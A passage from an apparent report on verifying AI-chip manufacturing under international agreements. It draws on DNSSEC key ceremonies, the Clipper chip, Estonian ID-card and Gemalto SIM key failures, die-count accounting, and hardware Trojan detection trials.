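The next change will also replace the algorithm. In February 2026, ICANN proposed moving from RSA to ECDSA and signing with both for a time to give resolvers time to adapt. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes 12 public comments, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns. According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to carry out the plan unchanged, introducing an ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists April 30, 2027 as the date for creating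 the new key.

DNSSEC supports ECDSA on two curves, P-256 and P-384, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 have cast doubt on P-256. ICANN made its plan months before that announcement and may have to reconsider it. A transition of two years or more would also be too slow if an algorithm failed suddenly.

### What the public can check and what it has to trust

IANA posts the scripts, logs, photographs and recordings from its ceremonies, along with independent audit reports. Anyone can compute the hash of the posted request and compare it with the hash read aloud in the recording. They can then verify the resulting signatures with the public KSK and compare them with those the root servers send out. Together these checks show that the HSM signed the keys Verisign submitted.

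The ceremony recordings don't show that the hardware security module (HSM) holds the only copy of the key-signing key (KSK). The camera sees only the outside of the sealed module, which would look the same if its maker had weakened the random-number generator or built in a way to read out the key. Somebody with a copy of the key could sign a false set of keys and send it only to one victim's network, where the ceremony's viewers would never see it.

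Another problem is that both sites are in the United States. *Signing the root in public*, written by one of the officers, raises the concern that the government could deny entry to officers from other regions. It suggests considering sites elsewhere, such as near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

The public also has to trust a single operator, and the three-of-seven rule restrains that operator less than it seems to. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) describes what staff should do if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. They film the event and drill open the deposit boxes that hold the cards, and the PIN is public. If neither site is available, staff make a temporary KSK in another HSM elsewhere.

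The officers' keys thus make secret use of the KSK difficult but not impossible. An officer who later tried to open a drilled box would probably notice the damage, and a torn bag would show at the next ceremony. IANA's safeguards work mostly by leaving such evidence. This suits an operator with a reputation to lose, but it may not deter a government that expects a crisis, which may not care what the other side discovers three months later.

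### A signing authority for governments that distrust each other

In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, Crawford and Chadwick describe a system that an international monitoring organization began to develop in early 1999. They don't name the organization, but its global network of atmospheric, underground and underwater sensors matches the one for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Each station signs its data, and a certificate authority vouches for each station's key. No member state would let the organization say on its behalf whether the data were true, so the members had to share control of the certificates.

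The designers rejected threshold signatures for three reasons. Using them at remote stations would have been complicated. Research from 1996 had found that in some schemes a small group of dishonest participants could forge a signature, or one participant could learn the whole key. Several governments also wanted DSS, a US signature standard whose keys could not be used for encryption, because they worried about spreading encryption technology. Nobody had a practical threshold version of DSS at the time.

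The organization instead put the quorum into its procedures:

1. A team travels to the station and watches it generate its key pair.
2. If the team members are satisfied, they send the public key to a key management center in messages that they have signed themselves.
3. A group of operators at the center checks the signatures and confirms that the observers were at the station.
4. If at least m of the n operators approve, the certificate authority issues the certificate.

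Crawford and Chadwick give no values for m or n. They say the organization kept both numbers as low as practical without depending on any one person, because every extra approval takes staff time.

The observers mattered most at stations whose equipment was too limited to produce a standard certificate request, which is signed with the new private key to prove that the sender has it. At the stations that couldn't produce one, somebody copied the bare public key from the device, and the people present vouched for it. AI chips can sign these requests but would still need observers, because the signature doesn't show whether the key is in a chip or on a laptop.

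By the time of the paper, a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data successfully. The human side was harder, because at least six contractors around the world had to agree on technical details and many staff members struggled with the concept of public-key cryptography. In interviews, people who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, while those who didn't understand it thought the burden outweighed the benefit. This is a worrying sign for co-signing, because operators who find the checks pointless may approve whatever they receive.

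The quorum also had a technical limit because it controlled only which requests reached the certificate authority. The authority's single key could still sign alone, so anyone who took over that server could have issued certificates without the operators. Crawford and Chadwick attributed the system's strength to the number of people, stations and kinds of sensor involved, all of which existed before anyone added signatures. A forger who got one false certificate would still have had to explain why the neighboring stations recorded nothing. There is no similar check on a phantom chip's certificate unless someone counts the real chips.

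### Spreading the key over chips from several makers

An HSM is also a chip in a box, so a government that fears an altered AI chip has the same reason to fear an altered HSM. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) describe a signing device they built, called Myst. It splits the key among chips from different manufacturers, so the key stays safe even if all but one of the chips are malicious.

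To create a key, each chip picks a random secret and computes the matching public point. The chips exchange hashes of their points before revealing the points, so no chip can choose its point based on the others'. The browser in True2F does the same with its number. The public key is the sum of the points, and the private key is the sum of the secrets, which no chip ever computes.

A group of chips signs with a version of the Schnorr scheme in which every chip must take part and an ordinary computer adds up the partial signatures. The computer collects the chips' public nonce values in advance and numbers them, and each chip rejects a number it has already used, so no nonce repeats. The chips don't have to communicate with each other while signing, which saves time.

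The prototype is a circuit board with 120 tamper-resistant smart-card chips in groups of three, and the chips in each group each come from a different manufacturer. Mavroudis and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 1% for both signing and decryption. Smart cards are slow, but this would hardly matter in a factory that finishes a chip every 32 seconds.

If each manufacturer independently has a probability p of having supplied a compromised chip, the chance that a group of k chips has at least one good one is

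1 − pᵏ

With p = 10% and three chips, this is 99.9%. A fourth chip raises it to 99.99% and adds only a third to the cost. The actual gain is probably smaller because the chances aren't independent. Two brands may use the same foundry or license the same circuit, and one government may have power over both companies. But the formula also overstates the risk in one respect, since three compromised chips are dangerous only if those who control them cooperate.

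Several groups of chips can hold the same key, so that one can take over if another fails. To copy the key to a second group, each chip in the first group splits its share into random pieces and gives one piece to each chip in the second. Giving each whole share to a single new chip would be unsafe, because a bad chip in the first group and a bad chip in the second might then know different shares and combine them to get the whole key.

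A manufacturer that has put a hidden off-switch in all its chips can stop all signing if every group, including the spares, contains one of them. Myst also relies on an honest operator to load sound software and choose the suppliers. A compromised computer with permission to use the device can't extract the key, but it can make the device sign false statements. Myst therefore removes the need to trust a single HSM vendor, but the witnesses must still decide what to sign.

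The obvious version for rival states has one chip from bloc A, one from bloc B and one from a third country. Each bloc could then trust the signature because of its own chip, much as Simmons's parties trusted their own channels. The prototype uses the P-256 curve, so a new version would need different cryptography.

### Root keys in ceremonies, factory keys under limits

A factory can't gather officers from several countries for each batch of chips. The DNS arrangement suggests a solution, which is to have a rarely used key authorize the keys used every day. Each co-signer could keep a root key in a safe and use it a few times a year to certify factory signing keys, which would sit in HSMs near the production line.

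| | Root key | Factory signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Certificates for factory signing keys | Certificates for chips, singly or in batches |
| When it is used | At a ceremony, perhaps once a quarter | Every working day |
| Limits | No other kind of statement | One factory, one chip model, a fixed number of chips, one week |
| If somebody steals it | Every later certificate under it is doubtful | The thief can certify at most the unused part of one week's allowance, if checkers enforce the limits |

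A factory that makes a million chips a year needs about 19,200 certificates a week. One quarterly ceremony could authorize 13 weekly keys for 20,000 chips each. An HSM can count its own signatures and stop at 20,000, but that doesn't limit a thief who has copied the key, so the limit has to be enforced outside the HSM. At the end of each week, the factory could submit a complete list of the certificates it issued. The co-signers would compare the list with their witnesses' count, then sign a hash of the list. Checkers would reject any certificate that was not on a signed list.

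The list also lets checkers catch backdated certificates. A chip stays in use for years after the weekly factory key that signed its certificate has retired, so checkers can't reject the certificate just because that key has expired. They could check that the certificate's date falls within the week the key was in use, but a thief with an old key can write any date. A backdated certificate would be missing from that week's list. Chips would have to wait up to a week for acceptance, but most buyers would barely notice given how long delivery takes.

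The co-signers don't have to hand over all 13 authorizations at once. IANA's pandemic exception shows that an operator can sign early and release the results later. Each co-signer could withhold each week's authorization until the latest count matched, which would give it a weekly veto without another ceremony.

Foreign witnesses are much more useful at the treaty body's root ceremonies than at each bloc's own, because both blocs depend on the treaty body's key and either might try to copy it. If the rule requires signatures from both blocs, bloc B gains little from watching bloc A create its root key. Bloc A could still sign false certificates with a well-guarded key, and bloc B is protected by its own signature. A signer like Myst would be best suited to the treaty body's key. Its key shares could also be kept in different countries, whereas IANA's practice of keeping the whole key at each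 site would give every host state a complete key to attack.

The parties also need to decide what happens when witnesses can't attend. IANA's emergency rules favor continuity because lapsed signatures would disrupt the internet. A missed chip ceremony only delays new chips and leaves the installed ones working, so the treaty body can forbid drilling boxes open or using stand-ins. A reserve of four weekly authorizations would cover a jammed safe or a canceled flight. If a host state kept the witnesses out for longer than the reserve lasted, its factory would run out of valid signing keys.

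## Watching keys go into chips on the production line

A co-signer that releases signing keys week by week needs a reliable count of new chips, and that count has to come from the production line. The closest precedent for watching the line is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Officers from two agencies had to be present whenever a contractor loaded keys into the chips.

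### A Clipper programming session

Clipper gave its users strong encryption that the police could undo with legal authorization. Every chip had its own 80-bit secret key. The government kept a copy in two parts, one at NIST and the other at a division of the Treasury, so neither agency could decrypt calls alone.

The split relied on XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the key is 1011 and the first part is 0110, the second part is 1101. Applying XOR to the two parts gives back the key, but neither part alone reveals anything about it.

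*The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) describes the original plan. For each session of about 300 chips, an agent from each agency would enter a vault at Mykotronx, the company that programmed the chips, and type an 80-bit seed into a laptop. For every chip, the laptop would use both seeds to encrypt the serial number, producing the two parts that it would combine into the key. Each agent would leave with one set of parts. The staff would discard everything else and might destroy the laptop.

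Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the more elaborate procedure in use by June 1994. Smid managed the program, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. A session went as follows:

1. Each agency generated a random seed and a second random value, called a key number, on its own computer. The computer mixed in the timing of an officer's keystrokes. Officers sealed the disks in numbered, tamper-detecting containers and locked them in a safe.
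2. The officers carried the disks to the programming facility, a room with the strongest physical security the government used. A safe inside had two locks, and it took an officer from each agency to open it.
3. The officers loaded their disks into a workstation, typed some arbitrary characters and entered the first serial number.
4. The workstation turned the seeds and the typed characters into a stream of random numbers. It took each chip's key and the first part from this stream and computed the second part with XOR. It then encrypted both parts under a key made from the two agencies' key numbers.
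5. A representative of the facility ran the programming device, which could handle about 120 chips an hour. The officers watched but were not allowed to program chips themselves.
6. At least one officer from each agency had to stay in the room. If that became impossible even for a few minutes, everybody left, and it took both agencies to unlock the door again.
7. At the end, the officers ran a program that erased the key data from the workstation and locked its hard disks in the safe. They left copies of their logs there and took the originals home, along with the encrypted parts.

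Under the original 1993 plan, a chip's key depended only on the two seeds and the serial number. Anyone who kept both seeds and had the cipher, which was secret at the time, could recompute every key from the session, but an auditor could also have repeated the calculation to check that the laptop had done it correctly. The later addition of typed characters was safer because the seeds were no longer enough to recompute the keys, but an auditor now needed a record of the typing to repeat the calculation. Joint key generation with public keys avoids this tradeoff because an inspector can confirm that the chip used their number without learning the key.

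According to the *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994), the facility programmed its first chip in October 1993, and the agencies held the keys of 17,000 chips by March 1994. Programming that many chips takes about 142 hours at 120 chips an hour. The procedure was never tested in mass production. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, which the government had abandoned by 1998. In 1994, Blaze had found that a user could replace the field the police needed with false data that the receiving chip would accept, after about 2¹⁶ attempts. The officers could not have noticed this weakness during a session, because it was in the design.

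### What the officers could not see

Clipper's officers took copies of the keys away with them, whereas witnesses under a treaty would be there to make sure that nobody did. Both agencies also belonged to the US government, whose NSA had developed the system. Their officers could stop one dishonest agency from collecting both parts of a key, but they would not have protected a foreign buyer if the whole government had wanted the keys.

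The workstation was the hardest part for the officers to check, because they could see its prompts but not its calculations. Staff wiped its hard disk before first use and installed shrink-wrapped software, and they repeated this if they ever lost control of the machine. That was a reasonable defense against someone breaking in, but not against a dishonest programmer, whose program could have saved a second copy of every key while showing the same prompts. In June 1994, formal control over software changes was still being planned, although the agencies had decided not to release any key parts until it was in place.

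Erasing the keys raised the same problem, because the officers had to trust the erasing program. Destroying the laptop would have been more convincing, since they could have watched it happen, but it would have been too late if the laptop had already sent the keys elsewhere.

The officers could not see inside the chips either. The cipher was classified, and the chips were highly resistant to reverse engineering, to prevent anyone from building compatible devices that lacked the government's access. An officer therefore could not check whether a chip had a hidden command for reading out its key. For AI chips, inspectors could open a sample of finished chips to look for such a command.

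Much of the procedure would still suit a chip agreement. Between sessions, the hard disks stayed in the safe with two locks, so neither agency could tamper with them alone. Everybody had to leave together, which kept the facility's staff from being alone with one agency's officer. The original logs left the building, so the facility could not rewrite them later. But the parties should drop the workstation that makes the keys and have each AI chip generate its own keys.

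### Where a modern line could install the key

A Clipper session took place in one room with finished chips, but an AI chip passes through several factories, often run by different companies. The stage at which keys go in affects what a witness can check.

| Stage | What happens | What installing the key here would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Needles touch each die (an unpackaged chip) on a silicon wafer and power it for the first time | Each die gets an identity early, but some dies with keys will fail later |
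| Packaging | Machines cut up the wafer and mount the good dies next to memory chips | Not practical, because the chip is normally switched off |
| Final test | A tester runs each packaged chip in a socket and sorts the good from the bad | Few chips fail afterwards, and a camera can see the package that belongs to each certificate |
| Board assembly | Another factory solders the chips onto circuit boards | Witnesses may have to cover many more sites |

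Nearly all high-end AI chips use an advanced packaging technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. One package can contain several dies, so the parties have to agree on what counts as a chip. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI notes that he counted the two dies in each package separately, so customers had received 3 million GPUs. If the factory gave every die a key at wafer test, a witness who counted keys would count each of these GPUs twice.

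Final test looks like the best stage for witnesses to watch. However, working dies would then travel from wafer test to packaging without keys, and somebody could divert them. The factory could burn a public serial number into each die at wafer test so that witnesses could at least notice if any went missing.

A test site could also cheat while registering chips. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee et al., 2025) presents CITADEL, a design that deals with this threat. When a chip first powers on, it computes an identity from the start-up pattern of its memory cells (a physical unclonable function, or PUF) and sends the identity to a central registry. A dishonest test site could read the identity in transit and register a counterfeit chip under it.

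CITADEL places the chip physically inside an HSM during registration. The chip uses a key supplied by the HSM to encrypt its identity for transmission to the registry. Other blocks on the chip can be held in reset so that they can't read the exchange. The registry refuses to register an identity it already has. After registration succeeds, the HSM moves the chip to its next lifecycle stage. Each such move requires a separate 256-bit key.

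The whole defense depends on the HSM. Raj and colleagues compare it to a cash machine, which a criminal may be able to destroy but can't turn against the bank. A chipmaker that sends its chips to an outside test house can reasonably assume this of the HSM because it can choose the HSM itself, but a rival state can't, since the party it distrusts may own the HSM. *InterPUF* (2026), a design for authenticating the parts inside a package, has the same gap. It treats no single company in the supply chain as fully trusted, but still assumes that chips enroll in a trusted environment, which witnesses would have to ensure.

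The witnesses should pay particular attention to refused registrations. If a counterfeit is registered first, the registry will refuse the genuine chip. A dishonest site would want to log the genuine chip as defective and throw it away, so the registry should report every refusal directly to the witnesses, who should keep the chip as evidence.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services, sign documents and vote online. Each card contains a chip with private keys. The state's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required the chip to generate these keys itself and never release them. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) found that Gemalto had generated some keys outside the chip. In several cases it had loaded the same private key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other.

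The fault affected 74,581 cards, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* says cardholders had renewed them at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. About 12,500 were still valid when the authorities announced the problem in May 2018, and the state canceled their certificates from June 1. The authorities knew of no misuse.

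Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discovered the problem when he found two cards with the same public key in the public certificates. This made him suspect that the keys had been generated outside the chips. He told the state's information security agency in February 2017, and it later asked the Estonian company Cybernetica to verify his claim. *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020), a presentation by the Czech research group CRoCS, shows that the first byte of a public key made on these chips should have been between 144 and 167. Some of the keys had values outside this range, which supported his claim.

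Gemalto denied breaking the contract. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that the police filed a claim for a €152 million penalty in September 2018. A Cybernetica manager told Postimees that the motive was probably to save time, because a card can take minutes to generate an RSA key.

This case shows the risk of relying on people in the room. The police had the machines at their own service points, but Gemalto had set them up, and a later review found that the police didn't know where the keys came from. The journalist Airika Harrik reported that security audits also missed the practice for five years. An official at the information security agency told her that an audit can't find a problem if the requirements are faulty. Faulty requirements don't explain this failure, though, because the contract clearly prohibited making keys outside the chip.

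A device that recorded the commands sent over the cable to the card could have caught the problem on the first day, because the recording would have included a private key being sent to the card. Even timing the process with a stopwatch might have raised suspicion. AI chips would leave fewer clues, because an ECDSA key is quick to generate and has no such pattern in its first byte.

Parsovs wants a technical solution that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious, and thinks threshold cryptography might help after more research. *Provably Secure Chipcard Personalization, or, How to Fool Malicious Insiders* had already proposed a way to load secret keys into cards without the manufacturer learning them.

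### The SIM card keys

Gemalto was also the world's largest maker of SIM cards, which identify phones to a mobile network. Each SIM card has a secret key, and the phone company needs a copy, so the supplier has to send its customers long lists of keys.

In February 2015, The Intercept reported that US and British spies had hacked into Gemalto's internal network and stolen SIM keys. The article drew on a secret British document from 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015) reproduces the article's opening.

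Six days after the report appeared, Gemalto (2015) announced that an operation by the two countries' agencies had "probably happened". In June 2010, it had noticed somebody spying on the office network of a French site. In July, it found that somebody was sending a customer fake Gemalto emails with malicious attachments. It could not identify the attackers at the time.

Gemalto denied that the attacks could have led to a massive theft. It said the attacks reached only its office networks, which didn't hold SIM keys. It also said the spies were trying to intercept keys on their way to phone companies. By 2010, Gemalto was widely using a secure transfer system, with rare exceptions. The company said it had never sold SIM cards to the Somali phone company that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys. In the leaked documents, only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM suppliers.

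Gemalto had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, and the lack of traces in its secure networks is only weak evidence that nobody copied the keys. But its explanation fits one detail in the leaked documents. The interception failed against Pakistani networks, and the company confirmed that it had used secure transfers with them.

Even the best witnesses on Gemalto's production line would have missed a theft of SIM keys from emails or file transfers between companies. Witnesses on an AI chip production line would also miss such a theft if companies sent each other lists of injected keys or seeds. The public learned of the SIM operation only through a leak almost five years later, which is far too slow for an arms agreement.

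### How many witnesses a line would need

TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reports a JP Morgan forecast that NVIDIA would ship 7.5 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in 2026, of which 1.8 million would be Blackwell and 5.7 million the newer Rubin. The split is out of date. In April 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Blackwell to make up over 70% of NVIDIA's high-end shipments and Rubin only 22%. The total is still useful as a rough volume for planning.

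At Clipper's rate of 120 chips an hour, 7.5 million chips would take 62,500 machine-hours. Eight machines could do the work in a year if they ran almost without pause. They would finish 17,000 chips in 20 hours, whereas Clipper's officers took about six months to oversee that many.

The number of witnesses depends on how the company arranges the machines. Suppose it has three test sites with three machines each, and two foreign parties, such as the buyer's bloc and a treaty body, each want somebody in the room at all times. Each party also needs a second person at each site so that the line doesn't stop when a witness takes a break. Clipper's agencies also sent two officers each. That makes 12 posts to fill around the clock. At about 1,700 working hours per person per year, each post takes just over five people, so the parties need about 62 witnesses.

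If each witness costs $200,000 a year, including travel and housing, the total is $12.4 million, or about $1.65 per chip. This would have been a serious expense for Clipper, whose chips cost about $15 each, a price some manufacturers already thought too high. It hardly matters for AI chips, since Huang's figures for NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, imply an average price of about $25,000.

Keeping witnesses attentive is a bigger problem than cost. Three machines running at Clipper's rate together finish a chip every 10 seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can compare that many serial numbers by eye and stay alert. Modern testers may also handle several chips at once, which would reduce the number of machines to watch but make each one harder to follow.

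### People, instruments and cameras

The planners of Clipper intended to automate the system and send key data between sites electronically. According to Oldehoeft's record of the NIST workshop in June 1994, somebody asked whether the agencies would still need people at the programming facility, and was told that nobody knew yet whether the automated system would provide enough assurance.

One possible instrument for AI chips is a sealed box on the cable between the tester and the socket. It would record the commands, count the public keys and sign its log. Each foreign party could supply its own box, so none would have to trust a rival's count.

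| | Can catch | Can miss | What the chipmaker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | A laptop wired to the socket, an unplanned repair, a missing tray of rejects | Data on the cable, small differences among thousands of chips | A spy who learns about its equipment and yields |
| Sealed box on the cable | A key that the tester sends into the chip, extra requests for certificates | What is really at the other end of the cable | A box that copies secrets or interferes with the test |
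| Camera over the socket | A certificate request when the socket is empty | Anything inside the chip or outside the picture | Pictures of its production methods |

The box works well only if the chip generates its own key. Otherwise, the party that built the box could use it to copy the keys. The tester would also have to send its provisioning commands unencrypted, or the box could not distinguish a command to generate a key from a command to load one. If an inspector contributes a secret number to the key, other parties' boxes must be disconnected from the cable while that number is sent to the chip.

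A camera makes up for the box's main weakness, as long as the parties can match the footage to the box's log. For each chip, the box could show a new random number on a small display beside the socket. The camera would film that number together with the serial number on the package, and the box would record the random number in its signed log, so an old recording would not match. The footage could stay in the factory until the parties had a reason to look at it, with only its hash leaving the building.

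Even with both, the parties would need people for events that nobody can script, such as a technician opening a tester, a broken seal or a tray of rejects going to the shredder. Estonia's experience suggests that instruments should do the routine checking and witnesses should understand the equipment well enough to question an unexpected change in its setup.

An automatic equivalent of Clipper's rule that everybody leaves together would also be possible, with provisioning stopping whenever a box or camera fails. At 7.5 million chips a year and $25,000 per chip, however, a one-day stop would hold up about $500 million worth of chips. A party could cause that delay by sabotaging its own instrument, so the factory should keep sealed spares from each party ready. It could also keep testing chips during a stop and lock them, still without keys, in a store that opens only when all the parties are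 present.

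## Checking that certified chips match the count and the design

Boxes and cameras on the production line record which public key came out of which socket. They can't rule out that somebody obtained extra certificates elsewhere, or that the chips in the sockets differ from the agreed design. Inspectors have to count the physical chips and compare the total with the number of certificates to find certificates without chips. They also have to open some of the chips and look inside to find altered ones.

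### A batch whose totals disagree

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of the uranium and plutonium in a plant and investigate when the accounts don't balance. Inspectors at a chip factory could do the same with dies, which are easier to track because they can be counted individually. The masks that print the circuits determine how many dies fit on a wafer, so inspectors can calculate how many dies to expect by counting the wafers.

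The table shows an invented batch in which each finished chip contains one die.

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 |
| Wafers broken or scrapped | 20 |
| Dies on the other 980 wafers, at 60 each | 58,800 |
| Dies that failed the wafer test | 18,800 |
| Dies sent to packaging | 40,000 |
| Chips ruined in packaging | 1,000 |
| Chips that failed the final test | 1,000 |
| Good chips | 38,000 |
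| Rejects destroyed in front of witnesses | 20,500 |
| Certificates signed | 38,200 |

Two of the totals are wrong. The three kinds of reject add up to 20,800, but witnesses saw the factory destroy only 20,500, so 300 are missing. There are also 200 more certificates than good chips. The extra certificates have at least four possible explanations:

- Somebody obtained certificates for keys on a laptop.
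- A tester crashed during provisioning, and some chips received a second key and a second certificate after the restart.
- Some chips received certificates and then failed a later test.
- Some of the missing rejects were working dies. Somebody recorded them as faulty, packaged them elsewhere and obtained certificates for them.

Comparing serial numbers helps identify the extra certificates. Suppose there are 38,200 certificates, and 38,000 of them match the good chips one to one. Of the other 200, 90 repeat a serial number that already has a certificate, 60 belong to chips that failed the final test, and 50 have serial numbers that no witness has seen. The factory may have crash logs that explain the 90 and test records that explain the 60, and it may be telling the truth about both. The co-signers should still cancel all 150 certificates, because anyone who holds the spare keys could use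 them to imitate chips.

Finding the missing rejected chips requires a separate search, starting with the shredder's records. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. This would help only if witnesses also counted the devices on the way there.

### Asking to see the chips

The inspectors can ask the factory to hand over the chips that match the last 50 certificates. They put each chip into their own socket, inside a metal box that blocks radio signals, and send it a new random number to sign. The only data cable leads to the inspectors' computer, so a laptop in the next room can't sign in the chip's place. The inspectors also keep every chip under seal until all of them have been tested. Otherwise the factory could load several keys into one chip and present it again under another serial number.

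Suppose the factory presents 40 chips to the inspectors and all of them pass. These are real chips that bypassed the count, and they probably came from the 300 missing rejects. That leaves 10 certificates without chips and 260 missing dies. If the factory claims that it has already shipped the 10 chips, the inspectors can ask for the address and test them there. The missing dies are harder to trace because, if they work, they could end up in a secret data center without certificates, and testing certificates would not lead inspectors to them.

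The totals can agree even if a dishonest factory secretly sells 200 good chips and gives their serial numbers to 200 keys on a laptop. The batch would then have 38,000 good chips and 38,000 certificates, with no unfamiliar serial numbers. To catch this, inspectors would pick certificates at random and ask for the matching chips. With 200 false certificates among 38,000, about 570 random requests give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. At a minute each, the checks would take less than ten hours, and they don't damage the chips. The inspectors could do them while the chips wait for the co-signers' weekly list.

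### Taking a chip apart

A chip that passes this test has the right key, but its circuits may still be wrong. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware Trojan. The most direct way to find one is to photograph the circuits and compare the images with the agreed layout, the file that gives the position of every shape on the chip.

A chip consists of a layer of transistors with many layers of metal wiring above it. A scanning electron microscope can show features a few nanometers wide, but only on the surface, because electrons don't travel far into the material. A laboratory therefore has to remove one layer at a time, which destroys the chip. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describe the usual steps:

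1. Technicians open the package with acid or, if several dies share a metal lid, with a milling machine.
2. They often cut through one sample to find out how thick each layer is and what it is made of.
3. They remove the layers by polishing, chemical etching or a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop before they damage the next layer.
4. The microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles, and software joins the tiles and lines up the layers.
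5. Software identifies the wires, the transistors and the vertical connections between layers, called vias. It can then reconstruct the circuit.

Mistakes in the early steps are irreversible, so a perfect result requires several copies of the chip. *SAMSEM* (2026), a paper on recognizing metal wires in chip images, reports that dust and errors in removing layers can hide critical connections. An inspector who finds a difference must therefore work out whether it arose in the factory or in the laboratory.

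If the chipmaker refuses to share the layout, inspectors can compare chips with each other. This would reveal differences between batches, but it would miss a change the factory made to every chip from the start.

### What detection trials have found

The most useful public trial is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues of four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate. Because nobody could add a Trojan to the finished silicon, he edited the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The rest of the team then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where.

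The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of transistors from which designers build logic. On each chip, four cells sat where the file showed only filler, and six were a different type from those in the file. In total, 40 of 3.4 million cells were wrong. The team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed only the lowest layer, which contains the cells. This took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the software comparison took another 2 to 5 hours.

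The search found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms, many of them on that chip, where a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures on a laptop. Their method compares via positions. It learns the normal pattern for each type of cell from up to 50 examples, so a flaw in one picture has little effect. It found all the replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed.

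| Chip | Cells | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method had a high false-alarm rate at 65 nanometers because it misclassified bright blemishes as vias. The older method worked better on those images, so a laboratory would benefit from running both.

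The perfect score calls for caution because the 2023 team chose the replaced cells at random. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. In three of the four chips, they found at least one pair of cell types that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. The 28-nanometer chip had five such pairs. Because the patterns are identical, a sharper image of the same kind would not help tell the cells apart.

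The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use if the designers apply it early. When Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types in those five pairs from a 28-nanometer processor design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A factory could still put a banned cell into the chip, but that cell would no longer resemble the one that belonged there. Rival states should therefore settle the list of permitted cells before they agree on a design.

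Both studies used pictures of only the lowest layer. To find a change in the wiring above it, inspectors would have to photograph the metal layers as well.

### From test chips to AI chips

Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which is several generations newer than the chips in these trials. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on the type of transistor that manufacturers introduced around 2012, and none on its successor from around 2022. They warn that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. State laboratories may be ahead of the published research, since the equipment costs millions of dollars and much of its practical use is in national security. But a treaty body that had to convince all its members would need methods they could all examine.

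Chip size is another obstacle. The 28-nanometer trial covered just under one square millimeter and took 36 hours. An H100 die covers about 814 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single layer, and the H100's smaller features would require finer pictures.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed this up. A laboratory could photograph a different layer on each of many copies of the chip, run several microscopes at once, or use machines with many electron beams. It could also limit the search to the part of the chip that protects the keys. If that part covered two square millimeters, imaging one layer at the 28-nanometer speed would take about three days. However, the inspectors would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip relies on that part, because, as Baker and colleagues note, a security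 block could be a decoy.

X-rays can pass through a chip without destroying it. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a three-dimensional image of a commercial chip with a resolution of four nanometers, fine enough to show individual transistors. But the sample was a piece less than five micrometers wide, which researchers had cut out of the chip. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that the data took 40 hours to collect and might in theory take one. An H100 die would make about 40 million such pieces, so imaging them all would take more than 4,000 years even at an hour each. The institute also has an instrument that doesn't require cutting out a piece, although its published images are less sharp. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges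 that such methods are still too slow to inspect chips on a large scale.

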